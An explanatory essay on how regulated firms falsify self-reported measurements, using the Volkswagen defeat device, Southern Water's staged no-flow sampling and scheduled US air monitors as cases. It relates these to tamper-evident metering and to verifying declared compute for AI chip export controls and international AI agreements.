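# Falsified self-reported measurements and tamper-evident metering in regulated industries, and what they imply for compute records

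## What is a self-reported measurement, and where can it be falsified?

A self-reported measurement is a figure used for regulation that the regulated party produces itself or pays someone else to produce. Car makers supply the emissions results that governments use to approve new models, sewage works test the water they discharge, and listed companies draw up their own accounts and hire a private firm to check them. Fines, permits and share prices depend on these figures, so whoever produces them usually has a financial interest in the result. Falsifying a figure means deliberately making it differ from the quantity it represents. Broken instruments and careless clerks also produce wrong figures, which outsiders may be unable to tell from falsified ones.

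### Why regulators rely on the firms' own figures

Regulators cannot afford to measure everything themselves. The Toxic Release Inventory, a US register of industrial chemical releases, covers nearly 600 chemicals and plants with more than ten full-time staff in some 400 industries. According to *Essays on Responsible and Sustainable Finance* (2024), the plants report their own releases and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) audits the anomalies. Such audits will tend to catch figures that change sharply from year to year and miss false ones that resemble the previous year's.

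The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls on AI chips, is also short of money. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) attributes its difficulties largely to a small budget and outdated technology. Avellar and Grunewald expect that even the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would not fully close the gap. They therefore favour checks that exporters and private auditors carry out alongside the agency.

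Regulators also rely on self-reporting because operators have better access and expertise. An inspector sees a plant on the day of the visit, while its operators can enter it at any time and know how the equipment works. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) starts from the premise that firms can audit themselves more cheaply and effectively than regulators can, but hold back for fear that the findings will count against them. The EPA's Audit Policy tries to ease that fear by lowering punitive fines for firms that promptly disclose and correct the violations they find. The paper compares these disclosures with the violations that ordinary EPA enforcement detected, and finds that the typical self-disclosed violation was relatively minor and more likely to be a reporting fault. Firms may have kept quiet about serious violations, or those that audit themselves may have had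 few serious ones to find.

Regulators can be badly wrong about what happens at the sites they oversee. In *Next Generation Compliance*, Giles (2022), who ran EPA enforcement from 2009 to 2017, puts the rate of serious noncompliance at 25% or more for most US environmental rules, and at 50% to 70% or higher among large facilities for many rules with big health consequences. Yet senior officials often assure the public that almost all companies comply. Her rates cover every sort of serious violation, so they are weak evidence of how common falsification is, and the EPA has no estimate for many rules.

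### The measurement chain

The measurement chain is the series of steps from the physical quantity to the regulator. A household that sends in its own electricity readings has the whole chain in miniature, with the supplier in the regulator's place:

1. **Sampling.** The wiring determines which current passes through the meter, and the billing calendar sets the dates of the readings.
2. **Instrument.** The meter turns the current into a running count of kilowatt-hours.
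3. **Record.** The householder reads the dial and writes the number down.
4. **Report.** She sends the number to the supplier.
5. **Audit.** Once a year or so a meter reader calls and compares the dial with the reports.
6. **Enforcement.** The supplier bills her for any difference, takes her to court, or lets it go.

One of the two ways to cheat in sampling is to choose when to measure. A householder gains very little from this, because the meter runs continuously and an early reading only moves consumption to the next bill. Timing matters much more when the measurement is a snapshot. A factory that knows the date of its yearly chimney test can run its filters at full strength that day and run them less afterwards. Volkswagen automated this with a defeat device, software that detected the official emissions test and made its diesel cars run cleaner during it than on the road.

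The other way is to change what is sampled. If a circuit in the house is wired around the meter, the meter still accurately measures the current that reaches it. US prosecutors allege something similar in a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, whom they charge with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the case, the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The account does not report a verdict.

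Altering the instrument means making a meter run slow or setting a factory analyser to read low. Everyone who handles the reading afterwards can be honest and still pass on a false number.

A householder can falsify the record by writing down a false reading without touching the meter. A running count protects the supplier fairly well against this. Someone who under-reports one reading by 200 units has to keep under-reporting, because the next honest reading would include the missing units. The gap between the dial and the reported figure remains for a meter reader to find. Separate daily values lack this protection, because a false value for Tuesday doesn't affect Wednesday's.

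Omissions happen mostly at the reporting stage. The householder has a second meter in the garage and never mentions it, though every figure she does send is true. An outsider can sometimes spot omissions by arithmetic alone. *Abominable greenhouse gas bookkeeping casts serious doubts on climate intentions* (2023) checked whether oil and gas companies' breakdowns of their direct emissions added up to the totals they had reported. On average, 38.9% of the companies failed the test, and in some cases the breakdown added up to more than the total. Sloppiness could explain much of this, since the breakdowns are voluntary and a company that wanted to deceive would presumably make its sums work. Even so, either nobody had made this easy check or nobody had acted on it.

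In industry, buying the audit usually takes the form of auditor capture, which need not involve a bribe. A captured auditor serves the firm it audits instead of those who rely on the audit, often because the firm chooses the auditor and pays its fee.

At the enforcement stage, no figure is left to falsify, but the chain can still fail if the regulator has the evidence and does nothing.

Who can detect a false measurement depends partly on where in the chain it was falsified. Most later checks compare one record with another, or a record with the instrument. A meter reader who finds that the dial matches the reports will pass a house every year, even if one of its circuits bypasses the meter. To catch the bypass, the supplier needs a second measurement of the electricity itself, such as the current leaving the transformer that serves the street, to compare with the total from all the meters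 it supplies.

### Tamper-evident, tamper-resistant and tamper-responding

Engineers have three main ways to protect the instrument. A device is tamper-evident if interference leaves a trace that an inspector can find, which is the purpose of a wire seal on a meter cover. It is tamper-resistant if interference is difficult, whether or not it leaves a trace. A thick steel case is tamper-resistant, though a skilled locksmith might open and close it without a scratch. A device is tamper-responding if it detects interference and reacts, like a payment terminal that erases its secret keys when someone opens the casing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) mention an extreme version for AI hardware, an enclosure that destroys the chip when it detects tampering.

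The marketing term "tamper-proof" doesn't fit any of these groups. *Tamper Evidence* (Smith, 2011), an encyclopedia entry for security engineers, treats the term as an aspiration and describes security seals as a basic example of tamper evidence that is often easy to defeat.

Tamper evidence is only as good as the audit behind it, because someone has to visit, know what an intact seal looks like, and report a broken one. Tamper resistance makes an attack take more time and resources. Tamper response works with no inspector present, but the device has to detect the attack even when unplugged, which usually requires a battery. For AI chips, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests exploring physical unclonable functions, circuits that derive a secret key from tiny manufacturing differences, as a way to avoid the battery. The same paper accepts that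 on-site inspections could catch some tampering with chips, but sees a clear limit to how thorough they can be.

All three protect only the device, not anything upstream of it. In the house with the bypassed circuit, the seal on the meter is intact. A seal would not have stopped Volkswagen either, because the company wrote the software itself and didn't need to break into anything.

### When cheating pays

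Economists usually model the decision to cheat as a gamble. Let B be the saving from cheating, F the penalty, and p the chance that the firm ends up paying it. Cheating pays when

B > p × F

Suppose false figures save a firm 10 million and the penalty is 50 million. If the firm is indifferent to risk and keeps the saving even when caught, honesty is more profitable on average only when the probability of being caught, p, exceeds 10/50, or 20%. If the regulator also takes back the saving, cheating pays only when (1 − p) × B > p × F, where B is the saving and F is the penalty, and the threshold drops to 10/60, or about 17%.

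For a firm that reports its own figures, the probability of being penalized for a breach, p, is the product of several chances. Suppose a breach appears in the measurements half the time, the auditor reports 40% of the breaches that appear, and the regulator acts on half of those reports. Then p = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. With a penalty of 50 million, the expected penalty is 5 million. If the breach saves the firm 10 million, lying is profitable on average, even though each check works at least 40% of the time.

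| Change | p | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10 | Yes |
| The measurement always shows the breach | 1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | Break-even |
| The auditor always reports it | 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 | No |
| The regulator always acts | 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.20 | Break-even |
| Measurement at 0.7 and auditor at 0.6 | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21 | No |

In this example, strengthening the auditor helps most. Raising the auditor's chance of reporting to just above 0.8 would deter the firm, whereas a flawless meter on its own would only make the firm indifferent. Smaller improvements also favor the auditor, but only slightly. Ten more percentage points on the auditor raise p to 0.125, compared with 0.12 for either of the other two links, so a regulator who could improve the meter far more cheaply than the auditor might sensibly start with the meter. But p can never be larger than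 its smallest factor. If the auditor reports one breach in ten, p is only 10% even with a perfect meter and a perfect regulator.

If the fine were raised instead, it would have to exceed 100 million at p = 0.1, and a firm can't lose more than it is worth. Adding a separate route to detection may be cheaper. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective and can help check a wide range of claims. If an employee's tip had just over an 11% chance of leading to the penalty, independently of the audit, the combined chance would exceed 20% with no change to the original chain.

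Giles would object that this calculation starts too late. In her experience, violations often result from a run of poor choices rather than a decision to violate, and the structure of a rule does more for compliance than any amount of later enforcement. That seems right for noncompliance in general. Falsification is deliberate by definition, so the gamble fits it better, but her argument still applies in part, because a rule can also reduce B or the number of figures the firm has to supply.

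### Why operators might declare compute

The same measurement chain applies to computing. An accelerator is a chip built for the large amounts of arithmetic that AI requires, such as a data-centre GPU. A declared compute facility is a data centre whose existence, hardware and use the operator reports to an outside body, called the verifier. The facility's usage record lists which accelerators ran, for how long, for whom and on what work.

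Export control already gives operators a reason to keep such records. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US rule in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the export rules' measure of chip speed, and adds that suppliers must keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers. A limit on large training runs would require fuller records. Scher and Thiergart describe operators who keep a register of what their chips did, then show that the unexplained chip-hours (a chip-hour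 is one accelerator in use for one hour) are too few for a forbidden run. Treaties would extend such checks to rival states, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers how to verify rules on both large-scale development and deployment. Some writers also want limits on digital minds (AI systems that may be conscious or have other claims to moral status). Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) tentatively argues that society must regulate AI reproduction and be able to monitor privately owned computers. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* explains the worry that software copies can multiply as fast as the hardware allows. Using compute records to count AI instances or digital minds is hypothetical. *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance*, an essay that favours preventing the creation of digital minds for now, names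 no way of counting them.

Much of a declared compute figure comes from the operator. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers calculate each customer's total compute as peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators. A visitor could in principle count the accelerators and look up their peak speed. Utilisation and active seconds come from the provider's own logs, and when utilisation can't be measured directly, the provider estimates it from billed hours or power draw. Avellar and Grunewald concede that most of their proposed checks rely to some degree on trusting the exporter or chip owner, whose documents could be false.

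Some data centre operators may not know who uses the chips they house. *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 the Malaysian trade ministry still had no details from operators about their customers based in China. The ministry plans to make data centres disclose their electricity consumption and their imports of export-controlled GPUs. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said that confidentiality agreements bound most operators, and that colocation companies, which rent out the building and its infrastructure, may have little idea who ultimately uses the chips inside.

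## How did Volkswagen's diesel cars pass a test they failed on the road?

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with its defeat device in the United States from model year 2009. In ordinary driving the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the compliant level of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that help form smog. According to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the scheme covered about 590,000 US cars, and the company agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts. The laboratory's instruments worked and its records were accurate, but the cars' exhaust was cleaner during the test than on the road.

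### A public test and a hidden switch

Regulators test new cars on a chassis dynamometer, whose rollers let the wheels turn while the car stands still. The car follows a prescribed speed profile while instruments measure the exhaust. The US profile for city driving, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds (about 31 minutes) and covers 17.77 km. The test conditions, including the speeds and the laboratory temperature, are standardised and public so that an independent party can repeat the test fairly. But a maker that knows the exact conditions can also design a car to behave differently under them, as Contag, Li and colleagues point out in *How They Did It*.

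In a notice of violation quoted in Autocar's *VW emissions scandal*, the EPA described a "switch" in the engine computer that compared the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure with the federal test procedure. When they matched, the computer used what Volkswagen called the "dyno calibration". (A calibration is a set of stored values that control things like fuel injection.) At all other times it used a "road calibration", which made the emission controls less effective.

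Contag and colleagues later reconstructed the software's logic, which treated each trip as a possible test until something ruled a test out. When the engine started, the software checked that the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil were within set ranges. It then compared the distance covered with the time elapsed. For each test cycle, the computer stored an upper and a lower limit on distance at every moment, and once the car had strayed outside the limits of every cycle, the software switched to road mode. A car at a steady 120 km/h, for example, has gone 20 km after ten minutes, farther than a car on the FTP-75 cycle travels in half an hour. Some versions from December 2014 also checked the steering, since a car on test rollers doesn't need to be steered, and ruled out several cycles if the wheel stayed more than 20° off centre for over a second.

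The software treated each trip as a test by default, which protected Volkswagen from the risk of misclassifying a real test and failing it in front of the regulator. If it misclassified an ordinary trip as a test, the car would only run clean for longer than necessary.

General Motors had used a much cruder signal in its Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Emissions tests then took place with the air conditioning off, so the software treated a running air conditioner as a sign that the car was on the road. In that case it enriched the fuel mixture to prevent stalling, which pushed carbon monoxide over the limit. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

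### What Volkswagen gained

The cars could evidently meet the limit on the rollers, but Volkswagen had a reason not to leave the controls on, because lowering NOx can mean more soot or worse fuel economy. Yacobucci (2015), a researcher at the US Congress's research service, explains in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that high temperatures and extra oxygen in a diesel engine reduce soot but produce more NOx, and that tuning the engine for fuel economy also raises NOx.

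Each way of reducing NOx has a drawback. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine lowers NOx but makes more soot, which loads the soot filter. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, against a required 120,000. A NOx trap, which stores the gas in a catalyst, fills up within five minutes and needs a burst of extra fuel to clear it. Injecting urea into the exhaust works better, but the car has to carry a tank of the fluid that needs refilling.

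Volkswagen faced these costs just as US limits tightened. From model year 2007, the EPA cut its NOx limit by more than 90% and held diesel and petrol cars to the same standard. According to the Department of Justice, Volkswagen engineers began designing a new diesel engine for the US market in 2006, and realised that they could not meet the stricter limits and also attract enough buyers. Thiruvengadam, one of the engineers who carried out the road tests, suggests three motives in his slides *WVU Emissions Research and the VW Saga*: keeping the price under $35,000, avoiding warranty claims and concealing how much urea the cars needed.

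Yacobucci notes that a BMW diesel met the emissions targets in the same road tests, and concludes that technical feasibility doesn't appear to explain Volkswagen's decision. This seems right, but the BMW was an X5, a far heavier vehicle with a 3.0-litre engine, so its result doesn't show that Volkswagen could have built a compliant car at the price it wanted.

### The road tests

Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, had seen high on-road emissions from diesel cars in Europe and wanted to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. It expected diesels sold under the stricter American rules to prove this, so it paid West Virginia University about $69,000 to test three of them, which the university did in the spring of 2013.

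Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. They drove each car over set routes in California while portable instruments on board measured its exhaust. They identified the cars only as A, B and C, but Thiruvengadam's slides name them as a Volkswagen Jetta with a NOx trap, and a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, both with urea injection. The two Volkswagens also took the official test on rollers at California's certification laboratory.

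The table gives average NOx in grams per kilometre, with the multiple of the US limit (0.043 g/km) in brackets.

| Test | Jetta | Passat | BMW X5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, FTP-75 | 0.022 (0.5) | 0.016 (0.4) | not tested |
| Highway, Los Angeles | 0.614 (14) | 0.344 (8) | 0.048 (1.1) |
| City, Los Angeles | 0.989 (23) | 0.809 (19) | 0.070 (1.6) |
| Hills near Los Angeles | 1.505 (35) | 0.671 (16) | 0.409 (10) |
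| City, San Diego | 1.480 (34) | 0.675 (16) | not driven |
| City, San Francisco | not driven | 0.815 (19) | 0.053 (1.2) |

Thompson and colleagues report that on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, the Passat 5 to 20 times, and the BMW around or below the limit except in the hills. The BMW's Los Angeles figure is higher than this summary suggests, but its repeat runs there varied too much for the excess to mean much.

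Malfunctions and cold starts don't seem to explain the high emissions on the road. A scan of each car's computer showed no fault codes, and the two Volkswagens passed in the laboratory, which suggests that nothing was broken. The laboratory test includes a cold start, which normally raises NOx, while the engines were already warm when the road tests began, so the road results should have been lower. The researchers also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. Its NOx emissions averaged six times the limit, but stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h.

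Still, tests of three cars could not establish why the emissions were high. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the vehicles they had tested, and offered ordinary engineering reasons for the Passat's results, such as an undersized catalyst or sparing use of urea. Thiruvengadam is explicit that his team found a gap between laboratory and road emissions, not a defeat device. Only the company or an analysis of its software could explain the gap.

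### The company's explanations

The ICCT took the results to the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB). Oliver Schmidt, Volkswagen's head of US environmental compliance, wrote to a colleague, "It should first be decided whether we are honest." If not, he wrote, everything would stay as it was. Thiruvengadam reproduces the email in his slides.

Volkswagen told the regulators that a software problem had caused the high emissions and that a voluntary recall would fix it. It gave notice of the recall in December 2014. The Passat software with the new steering check dates from the same month, when, according to Contag and colleagues, CARB had already begun its investigation. The date doesn't show who ordered the change, but a company trying to repair an innocent fault would have had little reason to make its test detection more elaborate.

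CARB kept testing, and after the two agencies demanded an explanation, Volkswagen's engineers admitted the defeat device to CARB on 3 September 2015. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the company disclosed that all three generations of the engine had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests. The EPA issued its notice on 18 September. Scientific American reported that within days Volkswagen acknowledged that 11 million of its diesels worldwide used the software.

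In November the EPA accused Volkswagen of using a defeat device in its 3.0-litre cars too, which emitted up to nine times the standard. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that Volkswagen officials then admitted that all their US 3.0-litre diesels since 2009 had one. When CARB's chair, Mary Nichols, rejected the company's recall plan for its 2.0-litre cars, she said Volkswagen had "continued and compounded the lie" (CARB, *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*).

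Thiruvengadam lists US settlements of up to $14.7 billion for Volkswagen's 2.0-litre cars and $1.25 billion for the 3.0-litre ones. Adding the $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties brings the total to about $20 billion, or some $34,000 for each of the 590,000 cars, roughly the asking price of one. If cheating saved the company $1,000 a car, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would have been profitable on average only if the chance of incurring those penalties was below about 3%. The engineers may have thought it was, since six model years passed before any US regulator noticed.

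### What the software contained

A road test can show that a car behaves differently outside the laboratory, and the code shows whether someone designed it to. Contag and colleagues, mostly from Ruhr University Bochum and the University of California, San Diego, collected copies of the engine software from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops and from car enthusiasts who modify their engines. The enthusiasts also trade internal documentation from Bosch, which made the engine computer. "We found evidence of the fraud right there in public view," said Kirill Levchenko, who led the study, in UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* (2017).

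The documentation called the test detector the "customer-specific acoustic condition", as if it controlled engine noise. Its output affected fuel injection and, in many versions, how much exhaust gas the engine recirculated. Documents dated before May 2007 contain no distance curves. Later ones describe checks for five test cycles, then seven in 2009, and some of the later software checks for ten.

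To search many versions at once, the researchers wrote a program called CurveDiff. It works through the code without running it and without a car:

1. It finds places where the software looks up two curves using the same input, the time since the engine started.
2. It checks whether the software uses the pair as an upper and lower limit on the distance travelled.
3. It extracts the two curves and compares them with the published test cycles. If a cycle fits between them, the software is looking for that test.

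The researchers ran CurveDiff on 963 versions of the software and obtained results for 924. They found a potential defeat device in 406, and in 333 of these at least one test profile was active. In 247 versions they confirmed that the detector changed the settings for exhaust recirculation. These figures don't show what share of Volkswagen's diesel cars had a defeat device, because they count software versions and the team tested only the versions it could get. But the detector was part of the company's engine software for years and across more than a dozen models.

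The team could not fully guarantee that the documents obtained from enthusiasts were authentic, though the key parts matched the code. They found no evidence that carmakers wrote any of the code. Bosch appears to have written it, with each carmaker then setting the values that determined what it did. Other firms also took part, including IAV, an engineering contractor that agreed to plead guilty and pay $35 million for helping to design and test the cheating software, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen*.

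Contag and colleagues also examined the software of a Fiat 500X and found a simpler mechanism, which cleared the car's NOx trap less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about as long as the standard tests last. Fiat Chrysler had said in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test, and it had not acknowledged a defeat device when the paper appeared. CurveDiff looks for distance curves, so it would have missed the Fiat's mechanism, which used only a timer.

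### Why certification and routine inspection missed it

A carmaker must certify that its cars meet emissions limits before it can sell them in the US, and must test cars again after production. Yacobucci points out that the manufacturer controls this second programme too. The EPA ran its own checks at its laboratory in Michigan, but on only a few dozen vehicles a year. Neither programme revealed a problem with Volkswagen's cars.

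More testing of the same sort would not have helped, because a car that detects the test will run cleanly every time. A more accurate instrument would only measure that clean exhaust more precisely.

Carmakers may adjust emission controls in some circumstances, such as to protect the engine on a steep climb, but they must declare every device that does so. Volkswagen didn't declare its switch. The EPA and carmakers negotiate these exceptions in confidence, as Daniel Carder of the West Virginia team explained in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, so outsiders could not have compared the declared list with how the cars behaved.

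Yacobucci describes European emissions standards that applied only when vehicles were produced, with no surveillance testing later. European governments did more testing before sale than the US did, but they also missed the device. This is decent evidence that the main problem was the kind of test rather than who ran it.

Regulators had plenty of warning that manufacturers might do this. The EPA had accused Volkswagen of installing defeat devices in 1973. In 1998, seven makers of heavy diesel engines settled similar charges for more than a billion dollars, after their engines passed federal tests but emitted up to three times the NOx limit on the highway. These earlier penalties evidently did not deter Volkswagen, and the official test remained predictable.

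### On-road testing and its margins

On 25 September 2015, within a week of the notice, the EPA told manufacturers that it might require additional testing to look for defeat devices. CARB also announced enhanced procedures for diesel cars. Inspectors can now vary the test so that a car's software has no fixed pattern to match.

Europe went further and moved part of the approval test onto the road. The European Commission was already preparing on-road tests before the scandal, and nearly all the organisations that supplied European data for the ICCT (2014) analysis of 97 trips by 15 diesel cars belonged to the group doing this work. From September 2017, new models had to pass both the laboratory test and a drive on public roads with portable instruments aboard.

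The EU allowed cars to exceed the limit on the road by a set factor, partly because portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones. A diesel car with a limit of 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre could at first emit 168 mg on the road (a factor of 2.1), then 114 mg from 2020 (1.43) and 88 mg for models approved from September 2023 (1.1). Critics reasonably complained that the first factor legalised emissions at twice the limit, but cars were actually emitting far more than that. According to a University of Michigan article, British, German and French authorities tested almost 150 diesel models on the road after the scandal and found about 90% of them over the limit, with average emissions more than six times the standard. Most of their makers claimed that their defeat devices fell under legal exemptions, whereas Volkswagen had hidden its devices.

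In roadside measurements in European cities, diesel cars approved under the on-road rules have since emitted much less NOx than earlier ones. Some of the difference may exist because the newer cars have had less time to wear. But the drop is large enough that much of it probably came from manufacturers having to fit emission controls that work outside the laboratory.

A separate EU regulation, in force since September 2020, tightened type approval, the process by which a national authority clears a model for sale. National authorities must now test some cars already on the market. The European Commission can run its own checks and fine a maker up to €30,000 per vehicle.

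On-road testing still leaves some room to cheat. The rules set bounds on conditions such as temperature, altitude and trip length, and a maker could design a car to run clean only inside those bounds. A tester can look for this by changing one condition at a time and watching for a sudden jump in emissions. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* introduces a seven-step method for testing vehicles, meant for governments and third parties that have no access to the cars' code, and illustrates it with two Mercedes-Benz C-Class cars.

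### Later cases

After the scandal, the West Virginia laboratory used the same method to test five Fiat Chrysler diesels from model years 2014 and 2015, on rollers and on the road (Besch, Chalagalla and Carder, *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*). In 2022, Fiat Chrysler's US company pleaded guilty to a criminal conspiracy over the emissions of this type of vehicle and agreed to pay about $300 million.

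In a settlement announced in December 2023, the American engine maker Cummins agreed to pay $1.675 billion, the largest civil penalty under the US Clean Air Act, over allegations that it had fitted defeat devices to about 630,000 Ram pickup trucks from model years 2013 to 2019. Cummins did not admit wrongdoing.

Japanese makers have mostly falsified tests or their records instead of programming the cars they sold to cheat. Hino, a truck maker controlled by Toyota, agreed in January 2025 to plead guilty in the United States. Its engineers altered emissions data over much of the previous decade and sometimes reported tests they never ran. Daihatsu, another Toyota subsidiary, stopped shipping all its models in December 2023 after an independent panel found 174 irregularities in its certification work. In some crash tests, staff fired the airbag with a timer, although the production car used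 a sensor. Repeating the measurement on the same engine could have exposed an invented emissions record, but better on-road testing would not have.

In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud. It sent two of them to prison, one for four and a half years, and gave the others suspended sentences. In England, the High Court ruled in 2020 that Volkswagen's software was a defeat device. A much larger trial opened there in October 2025, in which owners alleged that diesels made by Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën also contained defeat devices. The makers denied it.

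### The two conditions for the cheat

Volkswagen's method required that the car could recognise the test and that the company being tested was in charge of the car's controller. The car could recognise the test by its fixed speed profile and motionless steering wheel, just as a factory can recognise a test when it knows the sampling date. On-road tests make recognition harder but still possible, because a test with legal limits always differs somewhat from unrestricted driving.

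The second condition is harder to remove. Inspectors could demand the source code, but they would also have to confirm that the cars on sale run that code with the stored values they reviewed. Having an outside supplier write the software was no protection in this case. Evidence from Contag and colleagues indicates that Bosch built the test detector for Volkswagen, and that Volkswagen chose the settings that made it work.

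## How do operators falsify readings taken at their own sites?

Operators that take their own readings rarely need software to detect a test, because their staff often know the sampling date. Those staff can make sure there is nothing to collect that day, and colleagues who handle the results can alter them afterwards.

### Southern Water's missing samples

Southern Water runs 365 sewage works in the south of England. Until 2009 the regulator, the Environment Agency, sampled the treated sewage that such works discharge, but since then the companies have sampled it themselves under "operator self-monitoring". Ofwat (2019), the regulator that controls water companies' prices, found that between 2010 and 2017 Southern Water's staff anticipated sampling dates and made sure that no treated sewage was flowing when the sampler came. They sent sewage to another works by tanker or recirculated it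 within the site.

These "artificial no-flow" events worked because of a gap in the rules. A small works can have no flow for innocent reasons, such as maintenance or a quiet time of day, so Environment Agency guidance on self-monitoring counted a visit with no flow as a pass and did not require another. This gave the company a reason to stop the flow at a works with dirty water. Under a separate sampling programme, which came from EU law, the company had to reschedule the visit.

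Staff were not supposed to know the sampling dates in advance. Water UK, the companies' trade body, lists unannounced sampling among the controls that stop site teams from influencing the results. At Southern Water, however, lists of when the next sample was due circulated among staff, and the company did too little to keep the schedule from the people who ran the works. Some employees felt pressure from senior managers to stage the events.

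Southern Water later reviewed all 584 no-flow events from those years. It classed 99 as highly likely to be artificial and 71 as probably artificial, together 29% of the total. The company made these classifications itself, though outside consultants reviewed its method. It had originally reported that 5 of 298 works failed their permits in 2013–14. The corrected figure was 11 or 12, depending on whether the probable cases are counted.

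Failures at even a few works could lead to large penalties under Ofwat's price reviews. For 2015–16, Southern Water had reported that the works serving its entire population complied. The corrected figure was 97.41%, which would have triggered the maximum penalty of £16.8 million for that measure. Ofwat estimated that the company had avoided £75 million in penalties over the whole period.

Emails exposed Southern Water's scheme. The Environment Agency told Ofwat in December 2016 that it was investigating the company's compliance data, and in June 2017 Ofwat demanded internal documents. While collecting them, the company found irregularities in its sampling, and it searched about 3 million emails and attachments to investigate. To judge which events were artificial, the company compared them with the sites' telemetry, tanker records and other sampling data from around the same dates.

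Ofwat set the penalty at £37.7 million, its highest ever relative to a company's size, then reduced it to £3 million in return for £34.7 million in redress to customers. Southern Water also had to give customers the £91.2 million it would have lost through the price reviews, adjusted for the delay. If the company gained £91.2 million and risked losing that plus £34.7 million, cheating was profitable on average unless the chance of being caught exceeded about 72%. This estimate excludes legal costs and any criminal fine, and in 2019 the Environment Agency was still investigating the sampling as a possible crime.

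### Spills that Southern Water did not report

In a criminal case over different conduct, which ended in 2021, Southern Water pleaded guilty to 51 counts of discharging untreated sewage at 17 sites from 2010 to 2015, and the court fined it £90 million. The judge treated the under-reporting of spills as an aggravating factor (Johnson, 2021, *Southern Water Sentencing Remarks*).

The worst under-reporting was at Eastchurch in Kent, where the company consistently told the Environment Agency that there had been no spills. Johnson counted 257 discharges to the environment, lasting 1,177 hours. The permit required the works to treat 219 litres per second before diverting any sewage to its storm tanks, but the flow monitor could not measure above 200, so no reading from it could have shown that the works met its permit. A board across the inlet also held the flow to perhaps 100 to 130 litres per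 second, which made the works spill early.

Employees had told managers about the problem for years. One manager said that "end of pipe compliance" had always been king, meaning that the company concentrated on the quality of its treated sewage and neglected its untreated discharges. Johnson found that the company had focused on the measures that increased its income.

Environment Agency officers discovered one of the unreported spills after tests in November 2014 found high levels of *E. coli* in oysters near Whitstable. The diary at one of Southern Water's sites led them to a discharge of more than 20 hours that had ended the day before the tests. Johnson judged this spill negligent because it followed a fault in a contractor's computer system, but the company had still not reported it.

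During the wider investigation, staff refused to let officers take documents, and courts convicted three employees of obstruction. Ofwat had already fined Southern Water £20.3 million in 2008 for deliberately misreporting its customer service, according to Utility Week's *Breakdown*. In July 2026, the same judge sentenced the company again, for five pollution incidents between 2019 and 2021. The UK government reports that it had delayed telling regulators about them. Most of the 2019 to 2021 period came before the £90 million fine, so the case is weak evidence of whether the fine deterred anyone.

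### Air monitors that ran one day in six

To stage conditions for a measurement, operators need to know when it will be taken. In the United States, the EPA publishes the schedule for its air monitors in advance. Many fine-particle monitors have run only one day in six, and local agencies operate them for the federal government. A city whose air breaches the federal limits faces stricter rules, so local officials and factories both have a reason to want clean air on the days the monitors run.

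Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, tested whether operators acted on the monitoring schedule. He used satellite measurements of airborne particles to compare the air over monitored areas on days when the ground monitors were on and days when they were off. Because the schedule repeats every six days, it shifts through the days of the week, so ordinary differences between weekdays and weekends cancel out.

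Particle levels were 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap was larger when pollution was high and a city risked breaching the limits. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions.

An average of 1.6% is small. If particles at ground level fell in proportion, a city at an annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre would record about 0.24 micrograms less, which would matter only in a borderline case. The individual readings were also accurate. The error comes from treating monitored days as typical, and monitoring every day would remove it.

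### Monitors that stopped at convenient times

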